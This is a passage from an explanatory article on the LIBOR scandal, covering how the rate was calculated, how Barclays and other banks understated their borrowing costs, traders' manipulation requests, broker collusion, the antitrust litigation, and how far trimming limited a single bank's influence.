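# The LIBOR scandal and its lessons for pooling competitors' self-reported risks

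## What was LIBOR and how was it calculated?

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a daily estimate of what it cost large banks to borrow from one another for short periods. A trade association, the British Bankers' Association (BBA), produced it by asking a panel of competing banks what each would have to pay for a loan that morning and averaging the answers. Lenders and investors around the world wrote contracts that tied payments on mortgages, company loans and financial derivatives to LIBOR. In 2012 and 2013, regulators announced that several of the banks had submitted figures that suited their reputations or their trading positions. Hou and Skeie (2014), in *LIBOR*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counted four banks that had by then paid a total of more than $3.5 billion in settlements.

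Hou and Skeie trace LIBOR to 1969, when the banker Minos Zombanakis arranged an $80 million loan to the Shah of Iran and priced it on the funding costs that a set of reference banks reported. By the mid-1980s, the banks that supplied the figures were also borrowing heavily on LIBOR contracts, which gave them a reason to report low costs. This conflict of interest existed before the British Bankers' Association (BBA) took over the rate in 1986 to formalize its collection. The BBA administered LIBOR until ICE Benchmark Administration succeeded it in February 2014. The last panel banks stopped submitting rates in June 2023.

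### What a benchmark rate is for

A bank might lend a company $10 million for five years while funding itself with short-term borrowing. If it fixed the interest rate for all five years, it would lose out whenever its own borrowing costs rose. A floating-rate loan moves that risk to the borrower by resetting the interest rate at regular intervals to a benchmark rate plus a margin. A benchmark rate is a published rate that represents the current cost of borrowing in some market. *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), a UK Supreme Court ruling on the convictions of two traders, gives the example of a loan at 2% above six-month LIBOR. If LIBOR is 4% on the reset date, the company pays 6% a year, or about $300,000 for the next six months. If LIBOR is 5% at the following reset, it pays about $350,000.

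The lender could in principle announce its own funding cost at each reset. American banks once did something close to this, quoting loans at a margin over a "prime rate" that each bank set for itself. But *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) explains that the two sides of a contract have opposite interests in how to measure the price between them. A figure from outside the contract resolves this conflict and also lets a customer see whether a loan offer is competitive. The paper warns that the temptation to manipulate a benchmark is especially severe when a party to the contract also helps to set it, as was the case with LIBOR.

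Most of the money that depended on LIBOR was in derivatives, especially interest rate swaps. In a plain swap, two parties agree on a notional sum, which neither hands over, and exchange interest on it. Party A pays a fixed rate and Party B pays a floating rate such as LIBOR. On each payment date, whoever owes more pays the difference. Suppose the notional sum is $1 billion, the fixed rate is 4%, and three-month LIBOR is 4.29%. For that quarter, Party B owes Party A one-fourth of 0.29% of $1 billion, or $725,000.

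Traders measure such differences in basis points, each equal to one hundredth of a percentage point (0.01%). One basis point on this $1 billion swap is worth $25,000 a quarter. A trader with a large enough set of swaps could make or lose a great deal on a movement too small for an ordinary borrower to notice.

In September 2012 Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator whom the British government had asked to examine LIBOR, put the value of contracts using the rate at well over $300 trillion. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) lists $165–230 trillion in interest rate swaps, roughly another $55–60 trillion in related derivatives, and only about $13 trillion in syndicated loans (which several banks make jointly) and floating-rate bonds. These numbers are rough because no complete data existed. The estimate is based on the assumption that half of all such contracts used LIBOR, and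 other published totals ran as high as $800 trillion. The sums are also mostly notional, so the money at risk from a wrong rate was a small fraction of them. But an error of one basis point on $300 trillion, if it lasted a year, would shift $30 billion between the parties to those contracts, before offsetting each party's gains and losses.

### The question the banks answered

By the time of the financial crisis, LIBOR was a set of 150 rates, which the BBA published for ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths in each, from overnight to one year. Each currency had its own panel of at least eight banks, with sixteen for the major currencies. The BBA chose the banks for their reputation, the scale of their business in London and their expertise in the currency, with some regard to their credit standing. *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBOR's Credibility* (Cheun and Raskin, 2008), an internal New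 York Fed note, described a dollar panel of ten European banks (including British ones), three American, two Japanese and one Canadian. Deutsche Bank sat on every panel, so it had to submit 150 rates each morning.

From 1998 the BBA asked every panel bank the same question for every currency and loan length. It asked at what rate the bank could borrow funds if it sought and then accepted offers from other banks "in a reasonable market size just prior to 11 am" (ICE Benchmark Administration, *ICE LIBOR Evolution*, 2018). The loan was to be unsecured, so the lender would hold no collateral and would depend entirely on the bank's ability to repay.

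The word "could" meant that the BBA wanted the rate at which a bank would be able to borrow, whether or not it had borrowed anything that day. The Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator at the time, stressed in its penalty decision against Barclays, the *Final Notice* (2012), that submissions were judgements, not averages of the rates at which a bank had done business. Hou and Skeie point out that a bank claiming it could borrow $100 million for three months at 3.5% did not have to provide evidence or trade at that rate.

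Before 1998, the BBA asked banks at what rate one "prime bank" would offer a deposit to another, so each bank gave its view of the market for good borrowers in general. The new wording made each submission a statement about the bank that sent it. Ten years later, several weeks after newspapers had begun to question the rate, Cheun and Raskin still found widespread confusion about the definition among brokers and panel banks.

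### One morning's calculation

At Barclays, the submitters who decided the bank's figures worked on the money markets desk, which managed its day-to-day cash. The Financial Services Authority accepted that this was sensible, since they knew best what other institutions would charge the bank. Submitters could look at the bank's recent borrowing costs and at prices in related markets, such as derivatives or commercial paper (short-term debt that companies and banks sell to investors). Brokers also offered predictions of LIBOR.

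Between 11:00 and 11:10 London time each bank entered its rates, without reference to what the others were submitting. They went to the data company Thomson Reuters, which did the arithmetic for the BBA. Thomson Reuters checked for gross errors, ranked the submissions for each currency and loan length from lowest to highest, threw away the top quarter and the bottom quarter, and took the ordinary average of what remained. The result is a trimmed mean. For a panel of sixteen, with the ranked submissions written as $r_1$ to $r_{16}$, the rate was

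$$\text{LIBOR} = \frac{r_5 + r_6 + \dots + r_{12}}{8}$$

Here is an invented morning for three-month dollars:

| Rank | Submissions (%) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4.20, 4.24, 4.26, 4.27 | discarded |
| 5–12 | 4.28, 4.28, 4.29, 4.29, 4.29, 4.30, 4.30, 4.31 | averaged |
| 13–16 | 4.32, 4.33, 4.36, 4.50 | discarded |

The middle eight submissions average 4.2925%, which is LIBOR for the day. If the bank with the highest submission had entered 5.50% instead of 4.50%, LIBOR would not have changed, whereas a plain average of all sixteen would have risen by more than six basis points. Trimming therefore limited the effect of a single extreme submission, though a discarded submission could still influence the rate by changing which of the others counted.

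Before noon, the BBA published the rate and every bank's submission under the bank's name, including the submissions that Thomson Reuters had discarded. Anyone with access to a financial data service could see them. *Interbank rate fixings during the recent turmoil* (Gyntelberg and Wooldridge, 2008), an article in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, describes this openness as an attempt to encourage honesty, because customers would notice if a bank's dealings strayed far from its submissions, and its reputation would suffer. But the article also notes that a bank whose finances were in doubt would be wary of publishing a high figure, which might deepen the doubt and raise its borrowing costs further.

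### Why several answers could be reasonable

Suppose that just before 11:00 one lender offers a bank three-month dollars at 4.28%, another wants 4.30%, and a third will lend a larger amount at 4.31%. The BBA's question did not settle which rate to report, so two careful submitters at the same bank could have given different figures and both been right. Rates changed from minute to minute and varied with the lender and the size of the loan. What counted as a "reasonable market size" was a matter of opinion because the definition gave no number, though Hou and Skeie cite a suggestion that it was usually understood to mean a few hundred million dollars.

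For many combinations of currency and loan length, though, there were hardly any offers. Cheun and Raskin give the example of the seven-month rate, for which banks regularly submitted quotes with little or no lending to base them on. They suspected that the large number of rates encouraged formulaic answers, and they found that panel banks used different methods to arrive at their figures. In the second half of 2007, the problem spread from the obscure rates to the important ones, as banks became reluctant to lend to each other for more than a few days.

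If a bank had no offers to consult, the BBA's July 2009 terms required it to use "its market knowledge" and submit a rate that fairly reflected its opinion of its own cost of funds. The UK Supreme Court concluded from this that a submitter could reasonably choose from a range of rates on any day, and that the range would be narrower or wider depending on market conditions.

Trading was thin even in the most widely used rates. According to HM Treasury, three-month and six-month rates accounted for about 94% of the interest rate swaps and floating-rate bonds that used LIBOR, and three-month dollar LIBOR alone accounted for more than half. Duffie and Stein observe that banks made surprisingly few three-month and six-month loans to one another. A very large volume of contracts therefore depended on a small volume of lending, and submitters filled the gap with their own judgement.

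So nobody could check a submission against a single true number. The BBA dealt with this by averaging the submissions, which was a reasonable way to handle honest disagreement, since some banks would guess a little high and others a little low, and the errors would largely cancel. But when most of a panel's submissions are off in the same direction, the average is too, and trimming the highest and lowest submissions doesn't fix that.

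### EURIBOR, and two reasons to misreport

The euro had a comparable benchmark, the Euro Interbank Offered Rate (EURIBOR), which European banking associations set up alongside the currency in 1999. Its panel was much larger, with at least 40 banks between 2005 and 2010, and the calculation discarded only the highest and lowest 15% of submissions. With 40 banks, it dropped six submissions at each end and averaged the other 28. EURIBOR banks were still asked the kind of question that LIBOR had abandoned, which was the rate at which one "prime bank" was offering euro deposits to another. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2012) explained that a EURIBOR bank assessed the rate at which a representative bank could borrow, and did not have to give the rate at which it could borrow itself. A high submission was therefore a less direct admission of weakness, although EURIBOR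 submissions were also published daily under each bank's name. The question was also vaguer, though, because the rules did not define a prime bank. The UK Supreme Court thought EURIBOR arguably even more subjective than LIBOR, since a submitter had to consider loans between any two such banks.

Both HM Treasury and Duffie and Stein distinguish two motives for a bank to submit a false figure. The signalling motive was to appear creditworthy, since each bank's submission was published. During the financial crisis, this led some banks to report lower rates than they believed they would have to pay to borrow, a practice known as lowballing. The exposure motive was to move the benchmark itself, up on some days and down on others, because the bank or one of its traders held contracts whose payments depended on it.

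## Why did banks understate their borrowing costs in the financial crisis?

The fullest public record of a bank understating its borrowing costs comes from Barclays, whose managers feared that a high submission would signal distress. In June 2012 the Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million for lowering its submissions to avoid bad press and for letting derivatives traders influence them. The regulator quotes emails and recorded phone calls in which managers overruled submitters who wanted to report higher figures.

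### Barclays brings its figures down

In late August 2007, as lending between London banks dried up, the press reported that Barclays had borrowed from the Bank of England's emergency facility twice in a fortnight. Its LIBOR submissions were also high compared with other banks'. On 28 August a Barclays submitter estimated that the bank would have to pay at least 5.55% to borrow dollars for three months, and submitted 5.58%. He thought the day's published rates looked too low and invited his colleagues to draw their own conclusions about why other banks were reporting such figures.

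On 3 September the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gilbert pointed out that Barclays had the highest three-month submissions of any panel bank in sterling, euros and dollars. He asked what was happening at Barclays to make its peers charge it so much. The submissions were Barclays' own estimates, but Gilbert treated them as prices that other banks had set. People at Barclays believed their figures stood out because everyone else's were too low.

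Senior managers at Barclays were unhappy about the media coverage, and less senior managers then told the submitters to lower their figures, although the regulator could not establish where the instructions began. On 4 September a submitter said on the phone that Barclays was already reporting rates below the offers he could see, and that "internal political" pressure kept him from going higher. Later that month a submitter planned to bring the bank's yen figures closer to those of other banks, because high figures might start rumours that Barclays needed money.

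Barclays' derivatives traders wanted higher submissions at the time. On 12 September a submitter said that a high three-month dollar rate was worth about two million dollars per basis point to them, and that he did not know how much longer he could keep his submission high. The pressure to submit lower rates therefore conflicted with the motive to profit from derivatives positions, at least on that desk and in that month.

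Barclays' managers kept its submissions close to other banks' to avoid attention, a policy one treasury manager described as not sticking the bank's head "above the parapet". On 29 November 2007, every panel bank raised its one-month dollar submission, by between 35 and 48 basis points. Barclays' submitter could see an offer at 5.60% and intended to submit 5.50%. His managers overruled him on a conference call because 5.50% would have been 20 basis points above the next bank and they expected the press to notice. Barclays submitted 5.30%, in line with one other bank. On 4 December, a submitter complained to a manager that he had again submitted 5.30% as the one-month rate while paying 5.40%. He wrote that he would have submitted about 5.45% if given a free hand, and he worried that Barclays and the rest of the panel were contributing "patently false rates".

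The instruction became stricter in March 2008, when JP Morgan took over the failing American investment bank Bear Stearns. Until then submitters had mostly been trimming their figures so as not to exceed the other banks' by too much. On Monday 17 March, a submitter asked whether he should now set Barclays' rates exactly where the market was setting them, and his manager confirmed it. Barclays' dollar submissions changed as follows from the previous Friday:

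| Loan length | Friday 14 March | Banks submitting more than Barclays | Monday 17 March | Banks submitting more than Barclays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.78% | 1 | 2.55% | 8 |
| Six months | 2.70% | 0 | 2.37% | 5 |
| Twelve months | 2.63% | 0 | 2.17% | 7 |

Some of the drop may reflect a general fall in rates over the weekend, but that alone would have left Barclays near the top of the ranking. A month later a submitter put his cost of borrowing at 2.98% but said he would submit 2.74%.

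Markets calmed over the summer, and the British Bankers' Association reviewed LIBOR without changing how it published submissions. The instructions to submit lower rates resumed when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. On 18 September 2008, a submitter who had borrowed one-month dollars at 4.75% agreed to report 4.50%, which was still 50 basis points above the next bank. On 7 October Barclays submitted 5.05%, 25 basis points above any other bank. The next day a manager asked for a lower figure to show that the bank was not in trouble, and Barclays tied for the highest submission. Submitters still mentioned the press as a consideration in May 2009, though less often.

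Barclays spent more than a year lowering its submissions, but they stayed close to the top of the panel. Between September 2007 and December 2008, its three-month dollar submission was among or tied with the four highest 89% of the time. The LIBOR calculation excluded the four highest submissions, so Barclays' lowering alone probably had little effect on the three-month rate. Whether LIBOR was too low depended much more on the other banks' submissions.

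Barclays' employees were sure that other banks were understating their borrowing costs, but they competed with those banks and had an obvious interest in that explanation. Some rivals may have had cheaper funding. The submitter who complained on 28 August said himself that Barclays could borrow well below LIBOR if it found a lender with room to lend to it. But managers also intervened at HBOS, a British bank that failed in October 2008. On 26 September, a submitter there told a contact that senior management had pressured him to bring his rates into line with everyone else's. The economists Ángel Hernando-Veciana and Michael Tröge quote the message in *Cheap Talk and Strategic Rounding in Libor Submissions* (2019).

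Investors who sued the panel banks in the United States say in their 2022 complaint, *In re LIBOR-Based Financial Instruments Antitrust Litigation* (2022), that the Swiss bank UBS also admitted giving instructions like those at Barclays. The French bank Société Générale accepted in a 2018 settlement with US prosecutors that its managers had caused submitters to understate its dollar borrowing costs from May 2010. By then the panic of 2008 had passed, but lenders were worrying about European banks' exposure to Greek government debt. The signalling motive could evidently return whenever lenders had a new reason to doubt a bank.

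### How low submissions spread

Lenders could not inspect a bank's books every morning, so they took its LIBOR submission as a hint about its financial health. A low submission made the bank look healthy and was very hard to disprove.

Suppose that four banks would each have to pay 5.40% to borrow, and that outsiders judge each bank by comparing it with the other three. If all four submit 5.40%, none attracts attention. Now Bank A submits 5.35%. It looks slightly safer than the others, and nobody can prove that it couldn't have borrowed at that rate. Banks B and C do the same. Bank D still honestly submits 5.40%, but that is now five basis points above its competitors and its managers are reading about it in the press, so it lowers its submission to 5.35% too. The banks look equally sound again, but LIBOR is five basis points too low, and Bank A has the same reason to understate its rate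 as it had at the start.

This can happen without the banks talking to each other, because each can see the others' figures from the day before. No bank ends up with a better reputation than its competitors, but one that went back to 5.40% alone would stand out again, so they all keep reporting a rate they know is wrong.

A bank that reported a much lower rate than the rest of the panel would also invite questions, especially if its dealers were paying far more in the market the same morning. Barclays' managers wanted their submissions to be within the panel's range or just at the top of it, rather than below everyone else's. Even this could produce rates that were too low when true costs were rising fast, because the whole panel falls behind if every bank waits for others to report an increase first. In November 2007 a Barclays submitter put the true cost of borrowing dollars for two and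 three months 5 to 15 basis points above what he was about to submit, and remarked that a few banks were "belatedly" moving up to where money was trading.

### Why honest answers made sense in calmer years

LIBOR became the world's most widely used benchmark even though banks' submissions had been public and unverifiable long before 2007. Hernando-Veciana and Tröge try to explain both its long success and its failure with a model of cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make and nobody can check.

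In the model, each panel bank has a private borrowing cost, which is what it pays its regular lenders. It can also borrow from occasional lenders, who have to search for a bank and use the submissions to choose which one to approach. These lenders prefer a bank with a high borrowing cost because it will accept a higher rate.

If a bank reports less than its true borrowing cost, lenders expect to earn little from it and fewer of them call. If it reports more, more lenders call, but they want rates too high to be worth accepting. A bank therefore does best by reporting its true cost, even though nobody punishes false reports. Lenders and borrowers also find each other more easily when every bank tells the truth, so in calm markets honesty is best for the market as a whole.

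The trouble begins when a high borrowing cost might also mean that the bank is about to fail. Its managers now care what investors infer from the submission. If $c$ is the bank's true cost and $r$ is what it submits, they are trying to maximize

$$\pi(r, c) + E[\text{value of the bank} \mid r]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit from dealing with the occasional lenders, and the second term is what investors believe the bank to be worth after seeing $r$. In calm markets, the second term is the same for every $r$, so only $\pi$ matters and the bank reports $r = c$. In a crisis, the second term falls as $r$ rises. Because $\pi$ peaks at $r = c$, a very small understatement loses the bank almost no profit from missed offers, but it makes the bank look a little safer. Every bank would therefore understate, and because investors know this, they stop believing precise figures.

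Vague figures can still be credible. If banks report only to the nearest 10 basis points, a bank with a true cost of 4.33% reports 4.30%, and readers understand that its cost is between 4.25% and 4.35%. To look better, the bank would have to report 4.20%, and a lie of that size might drive away too many lenders to be worthwhile. This works only if the steps are wide enough, and they have to be wider when investors are more worried about default, because the temptation to understate is greater.

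They also have to be wider when there are many potential lenders. More lenders compete harder and offer lower rates, so a bank loses less by deterring those that charge more. In the model, the number of lenders matters only when the bank's health is in some doubt, and it matters more as the doubt grows.

Hernando-Veciana and Tröge tested the idea by studying when banks rounded their submissions. They measured a bank's risk by its credit default swap spread, the yearly price of insurance against its default, and found that banks rounded more often as this spread rose. Banks also rounded more for short loans, where trading was busiest. If they had been rounding simply because they lacked information, one would expect them to round less for these loans, since submitters had more trades to go on.

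This is evidence that banks' submissions became less precise under stress, not that they were too low. The model can't be used to tell whether they were too low, because if every bank submitted its true cost minus 20 basis points, and every lender knew it, the submissions would be just as informative as honest ones. Hernando-Veciana and Tröge think this may be a fair description of 2008 and 2009. A lender choosing between banks could add the 20 basis points back. But a company whose loan payments depended on LIBOR would still pay 20 basis points too little, and its lender would lose the same amount, even if everyone knew the submissions were too low.

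The model also leaves out the race between banks, because it assumes a panel so large that no bank's submission affects another's choice. Hernando-Veciana and Tröge discuss a model by Chen (2013) in which lying has a direct cost to the bank. As that cost shrinks to zero, submissions fall without limit. In reality a bank could not report an arbitrarily low rate. Hernando-Veciana and Tröge expect that if there were a floor on submissions and the temptation to understate were strong enough, every bank would report the floor.

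### Did the banks act separately or together?

Banks could have competed to report lower borrowing costs without any agreement, but they could also have agreed to do so. The difference matters in American law because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade but does not apply when firms make the same decision independently.

Investors began suing the panel banks in 2011, alleging that the sixteen banks on the dollar panel had conspired from 2007 to hold dollar LIBOR down. Many of the investors held swaps or bonds that paid them LIBOR, so a lower rate reduced their income. *Deutsche Bank Wins Summary Judgment in USD LIBOR MDL*, by Paul, Weiss, which represented Deutsche Bank, lists the motives the investors alleged: to project strength, to avoid the damage of being an outlier, and to keep a place on the panel. *Complete victory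 in 15-year LIBOR antitrust litigation*, by Davis Polk, which coordinated the banks' joint defence, adds a motive that the banks would have shared. If one bank appeared to be in trouble, the panic might spread to the others, so all of them had an interest in no bank standing out.

Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the antitrust claims in 2013, ruling that the investors had not alleged the kind of injury that competition law covers. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed this in 2016 and sent the case back. The banks eventually handed over nearly 3.8 million documents and more than 93,000 audio files. The *Memorandum of Law in Support of OTC Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion* (2025), a court filing, names twelve banks that paid to settle the class action by investors who had dealt with banks directly, including Barclays, Citibank, HSBC and Société Générale.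 A settlement is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a bank may also pay to end a lawsuit that has lasted more than ten years.

On 25 September 2025, Judge Buchwald granted summary judgment to the remaining banks, ending the case without a trial because she thought no reasonable jury could find for the investors. She called the alleged conspiracy "economically senseless". King & Spalding, who acted for NatWest, explain that the banks both borrowed and lent at LIBOR, so a lower rate would have cost them money as well as saving it. The judge therefore required stronger evidence than usual, and she found no direct evidence of an agreement.

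She also held that the investors could not show that LIBOR had been lower than it would otherwise have been. According to Paul, Weiss, she thought that their experts had relied on poor data and had failed to separate the effects of a conspiracy from those of the financial crisis. She considered the messages about low submissions too infrequent to prove that banks had suppressed the rate throughout the period.

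This does not contradict the findings about Barclays. The Financial Services Authority had to show only that Barclays took press coverage into account, which the definition of LIBOR did not permit, while the investors had to show that sixteen banks agreed to do something similar and that the published average moved as a result. A bank can understate its costs for a year without the investors' claim being true, particularly if the calculation usually excludes its figure.

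The investors have appealed. Among them are the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Yale University, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on behalf of failed American banks. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger competition enforcement, filed a brief in their support in May 2026. (It discloses that some of its board members or advisers, or their law firms, represent the investors, and says that they took no part in the decision to file.)

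Much of the dispute is about what bank employees meant. A submitter at Bank of America testified to "a market consensus around the setting of LIBOR". Judge Buchwald thought the submitter might only have been tracking where the market was heading. A submitter at Credit Suisse spoke of a consensus about where LIBOR would fix on a given day, and the judge thought he was more likely describing a prediction than a plan. The Institute replies that a jury should choose between two reasonable readings.

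The investors also found 367 occasions on which panel banks had apparently told brokers what they planned to submit. The judge found the overall picture too unclear to suggest an agreement. Barclays' emails confirm that such information circulated. On 28 November 2007, one of its submitters already knew from brokers that another bank intended to report 5.15% for two and three months. This was a breakdown in the process, because the banks were supposed to submit without reference to one another. The calls are hard to interpret because the information would have helped any bank trying to stay close to the others, but it would also have helped banks keep to an agreement if they had one.

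The Institute considers it implausible that the banks acted independently. It argues that sixteen banks are too many to coordinate without communicating, as economists expect three or four large firms to do, and that no bank could follow a leader because the rules kept each day's submissions private until publication. Yet the submissions stayed close together in 2008, when the banks' true borrowing costs should have been diverging.

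That argument overlooks how much a bank could learn from the previous day's figures. Barclays' managers could know roughly what other banks were submitting, and want to submit something similar, without any agreement. Rounding may also explain part of why the submissions were so close. Hernando-Veciana and Tröge point out that economists have cited stable, bunched submissions as signs of a cartel, but that frightened banks reporting only in coarse steps would produce some of the same pattern.

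The Institute makes a stronger argument when it says that a bank could have its own reason to report a low rate and still not have acted alone. Every injury that a cartel causes could also result from separate decisions, and the Second Circuit had criticized Judge Buchwald's reasoning on this point in 2016. The reputational motive also remains possible even though banks were on both sides of LIBOR contracts. Banks that feared a general panic could have wanted a lower LIBOR even if it earned them nothing on their loans and swaps. But the same fear would have led each bank to report lower rates without any agreement, so the motive alone cannot show whether the banks acted together.

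On the public evidence, separate decisions are enough to explain what happened at Barclays, and nobody has yet proved a conspiracy across the panel. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early October 2026. If the Second Circuit reverses the judgment, the investors could still present their evidence to a jury.

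## How did traders move the rate, and how much did trimming protect it?

Derivatives traders moved LIBOR by asking submitters to report slightly higher or lower rates than they otherwise would have, because the traders' contracts paid according to the published rate. Traders at Barclays were doing this by January 2005, long before the bank's managers had any reason to hide a high borrowing cost. The trimmed mean limited how far a single bank could move the rate, but it gave less protection against groups of banks and none against an error shared by the whole panel.

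### Requests inside the bank

The Financial Services Authority found that at least 14 derivatives traders at Barclays asked the bank's submitters for particular figures. It counted at least 173 requests for dollar LIBOR, 58 for EURIBOR and 26 for yen LIBOR between January 2005 and June 2009. Traders also asked in person, so the true number was probably higher. They discussed the requests openly on the trading floor, and at least one shouted across the desk before making a request to check that nobody wanted the rate moved the other way.

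The rate mattered far more on some days than on others. Each swap resets on its own schedule, but most interest rate futures (standardized contracts traded on an exchange) settle together on one Wednesday in each of March, June, September and December, at a price that depends on the benchmark published that Monday. On Friday 10 March 2006, a Barclays trader told a submitter that the desk had about $80 billion of contracts depending on Monday's three-month dollar rate, and asked for 4.90% or lower. A one basis point change in the rate, on $80 billion for three months, is worth $2 million. On Monday the submitter wrote to another trader on the desk: "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting".

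Most of the changes were about this small, and their direction depended on the trader's positions. On 19 February 2007, a trader asked for a low one-month EURIBOR submission, a high three-month one and a low six-month one. Barclays lowered its one-month and six-month submissions by one basis point each and raised its three-month submission by two. On the previous working day, 26 banks had submitted a higher three-month rate than Barclays, but on the 19th only one did. A wish to look creditworthy cannot explain this pattern.

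Traders' requests were also hard to spot from outside, because a request might change only one figure for one day. Lowballing pushes a bank's figures down for months, so a journalist can compare them with other measures of the bank's health. In December 2006, for example, a trader in New York asked for a low three-month dollar rate on the following Monday. Barclays lowered its submission by half a basis point that Monday, then put it back up. The UK Supreme Court points out that an observer would have needed to know the trader's positions even to guess which way the bank wanted the rate to go.

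The Financial Services Authority checked how often submitters complied with 111 of the dollar requests by comparing Barclays' submission, and its rank on the panel, with those of the day before. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% went against it, and the rest were unclear. For 42 EURIBOR requests, 86% were consistent. Some of these matches would have occurred by chance, because submissions also move on days without requests.

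The submitters' replies are better evidence than the traders' requests. In March 2006, one submitter told a trader who wanted a low three-month rate that he would submit 4.925% but would otherwise have chosen at least 4.93%. One submitter later admitted to the regulator that he had moved figures by a basis point or two to oblige traders, though he thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the rates he sent. Another denied taking the requests into account. Courts later disagreed on whether a figure chosen this way was a criminal lie.

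### Help from other banks

Barclays supplied only one of 16 dollar LIBOR submissions and one of more than 40 for EURIBOR, so its traders sought help from other banks. Between February 2006 and October 2007, they sent at least 63 requests to traders at those banks, who were supposed to pass them on to their own submitters. All but seven concerned EURIBOR. Barclays' traders also forwarded at least 20 EURIBOR requests from traders at other panel banks, sometimes blind-copying the person who had asked as proof.

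The most elaborate plan in the Barclays case was for Monday 19 March 2007, when three-month EURIBOR would determine the settlement price of the March futures. A euro trader at Barclays had been discussing it since December. He intended to buy futures that would gain from a low rate, and he understood that a trader at another panel bank and someone at a hedge fund were building similar positions. As the day approached, he asked traders at three other panel banks and a submitter at Barclays for low submissions.

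He also tried to influence submitters who had no part in the plan. Submitters looked at what banks were paying for cash, so a large bank could nudge other banks' submissions by raising or lowering its bids for loans. On the morning of the 19th, he heard that Barclays was bidding for three-month money, which would tend to push the rate up. He contacted the colleague responsible and the bidding stopped. Afterwards he told one of his contacts that the plan had taken two months to prepare and that "the trick is you must not do this alone". The traders were pleased with the result, but that does not show how far the rate moved.

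Every derivative has two sides, so a trader at another bank might well lose from the movement that his friend at Barclays wanted. According to the Financial Services Authority's notice on UBS, one of the bank's traders got around this conflict by making deals with traders at other panel banks that gave them and him the same interest in where yen LIBOR went. He then asked for their help in moving it.

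The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) describes theoretical work on such alliances by its researchers and colleagues in Berlin. They concluded that it was possible for whole subsets of the major banks to collude, contrary to the prevailing view. In 2013, the European Commission settled with eight financial institutions for €1.7 billion over an alleged cartel in interest rate derivatives (Pascall, in *Tail Wagging the Dog*, discusses the case under EU competition law). American investors made a different allegation about the dollar panel.

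### Help from brokers

Interdealer brokers arrange trades between banks, so they see more of the market than any one bank does. The FCA's *ICAP Europe Limited fined £14 million for significant failings* describes ICAP as the largest of them and explains that its brokers gave clients, including panel banks, their predictions for LIBOR. (The Financial Services Authority became the Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, in April 2013.) A submitter with few real offers to go on had good reason to read these predictions.

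The UBS traders realized they could reach several panel banks at once through the same channel. Mortgage Solutions' *ICAP Europe fined £14m for 'significant failings' in relation to LIBOR* (2013) reports that, at various times between October 2006 and November 2010, ICAP brokers colluded with the traders by emailing skewed predictions of yen LIBOR to panel banks. A submitter who believed these predictions would submit a distorted rate without knowing that anyone had asked for one.

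UBS traders paid brokers for this kind of help. The Conversation's *The choreography of enforcement in the UBS case* quotes a message of 18 September 2008 in which a trader offered a broker $50,000 or $100,000 to keep six-month yen LIBOR as low as possible. UBS paid this broker's firm through commission on at least nine wash trades, which are pairs of trades that cancel out and serve only to generate a fee. TradeArabia's *How UBS manipulated interest rates* reports that UBS also paid brokers £15,000 a quarter for at least 18 months.

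The practice was larger at UBS than at Barclays in other ways too. Compliance Week reports that the regulator found at least 2,000 documented requests for improper submissions. Some UBS submitters didn't need a request, because they were traders who made or lost money on the rates they submitted. The FCA's *UBS fined £160 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* describes combining the two jobs as a fundamental flaw in the bank's organization.

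### What half a basis point was worth

A single request can rarely be traced to the published rate, but the UK Supreme Court gives one example, taken from an American appeal judgment. In November 2005, Matthew Connolly supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York. They were due to receive one-month dollar LIBOR on about $15 billion, so he emailed the submitter in London to say that they would prefer it higher. The submitter had planned to report 4.29% but reported 4.295%.

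His figure was one of the eight that counted that day, and the other seven were all 4.29%. LIBOR was therefore

$$\frac{7 \times 4.29 + 4.295}{8} = 4.290625$$

which appeared as 4.29063%. With an honest submission it would have been 4.29%. The difference is one sixteenth of a basis point, and on $15 billion for one month it comes to

$$\$15{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00000625 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx \$7{,}800$$

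This is a small sum for a bank of that size, but it took one email, and traders could ask again the next day. Barclays' dollar traders made requests on 16 of the 20 days in February 2006 on which the bank submitted rates. The same movement also caused gains or losses for everyone else whose contracts used the rate that morning.

If the submitter had reported 5% and the figure had passed the check for gross errors, Thomson Reuters would still have trimmed it from the average. The lowest of the four submissions above Deutsche Bank's actual one would have taken its place, so that other bank's figure limited how much Deutsche Bank could gain. Trimming therefore limited a dishonest bank's influence on the rate but didn't remove it.

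### What trimming could stop

Traders understood that a discarded submission could still be useful. A bank that moves to one end of the ranking pushes another bank's figure out of the discarded group and into the average. In February 2006 a Barclays trader asked for high one-month and three-month submissions, and hoped that the bank would be "kicked out" of the average. In March another trader hoped that a very low submission would have the same result.

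Suppose sixteen banks honestly submit rates of 4.00%, 4.01% and so on up to 4.15%. LIBOR is the average of the middle eight, from 4.04% to 4.11%, which is 4.075%.

Now the bank at 4.15% reports 3.90% instead. The calculation discards this figure along with the three next lowest, which are 4.00%, 4.01% and 4.02%. That leaves 4.03%, which now counts. At the top, it still discards four figures, and because nobody has submitted 4.15% the fourth is 4.11%. The average therefore runs from 4.03% to 4.10%, and LIBOR is 4.065%, one basis point lower than before. The bank could have achieved exactly the same by reporting 4.03%, which would not have looked strange to anybody. (This is why economists later searched for submissions bunched around the cut-off.)

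The table shows how far three kinds of average would fall if more banks joined in. The median is the middle figure of a panel or, with sixteen banks, the average of the middle two.

| What the banks do | Fall in plain average (basis points) | Fall in trimmed mean | Fall in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bank reports 3.90% | 1.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest four report 3.90% | 5.88 | 4 | 4 |
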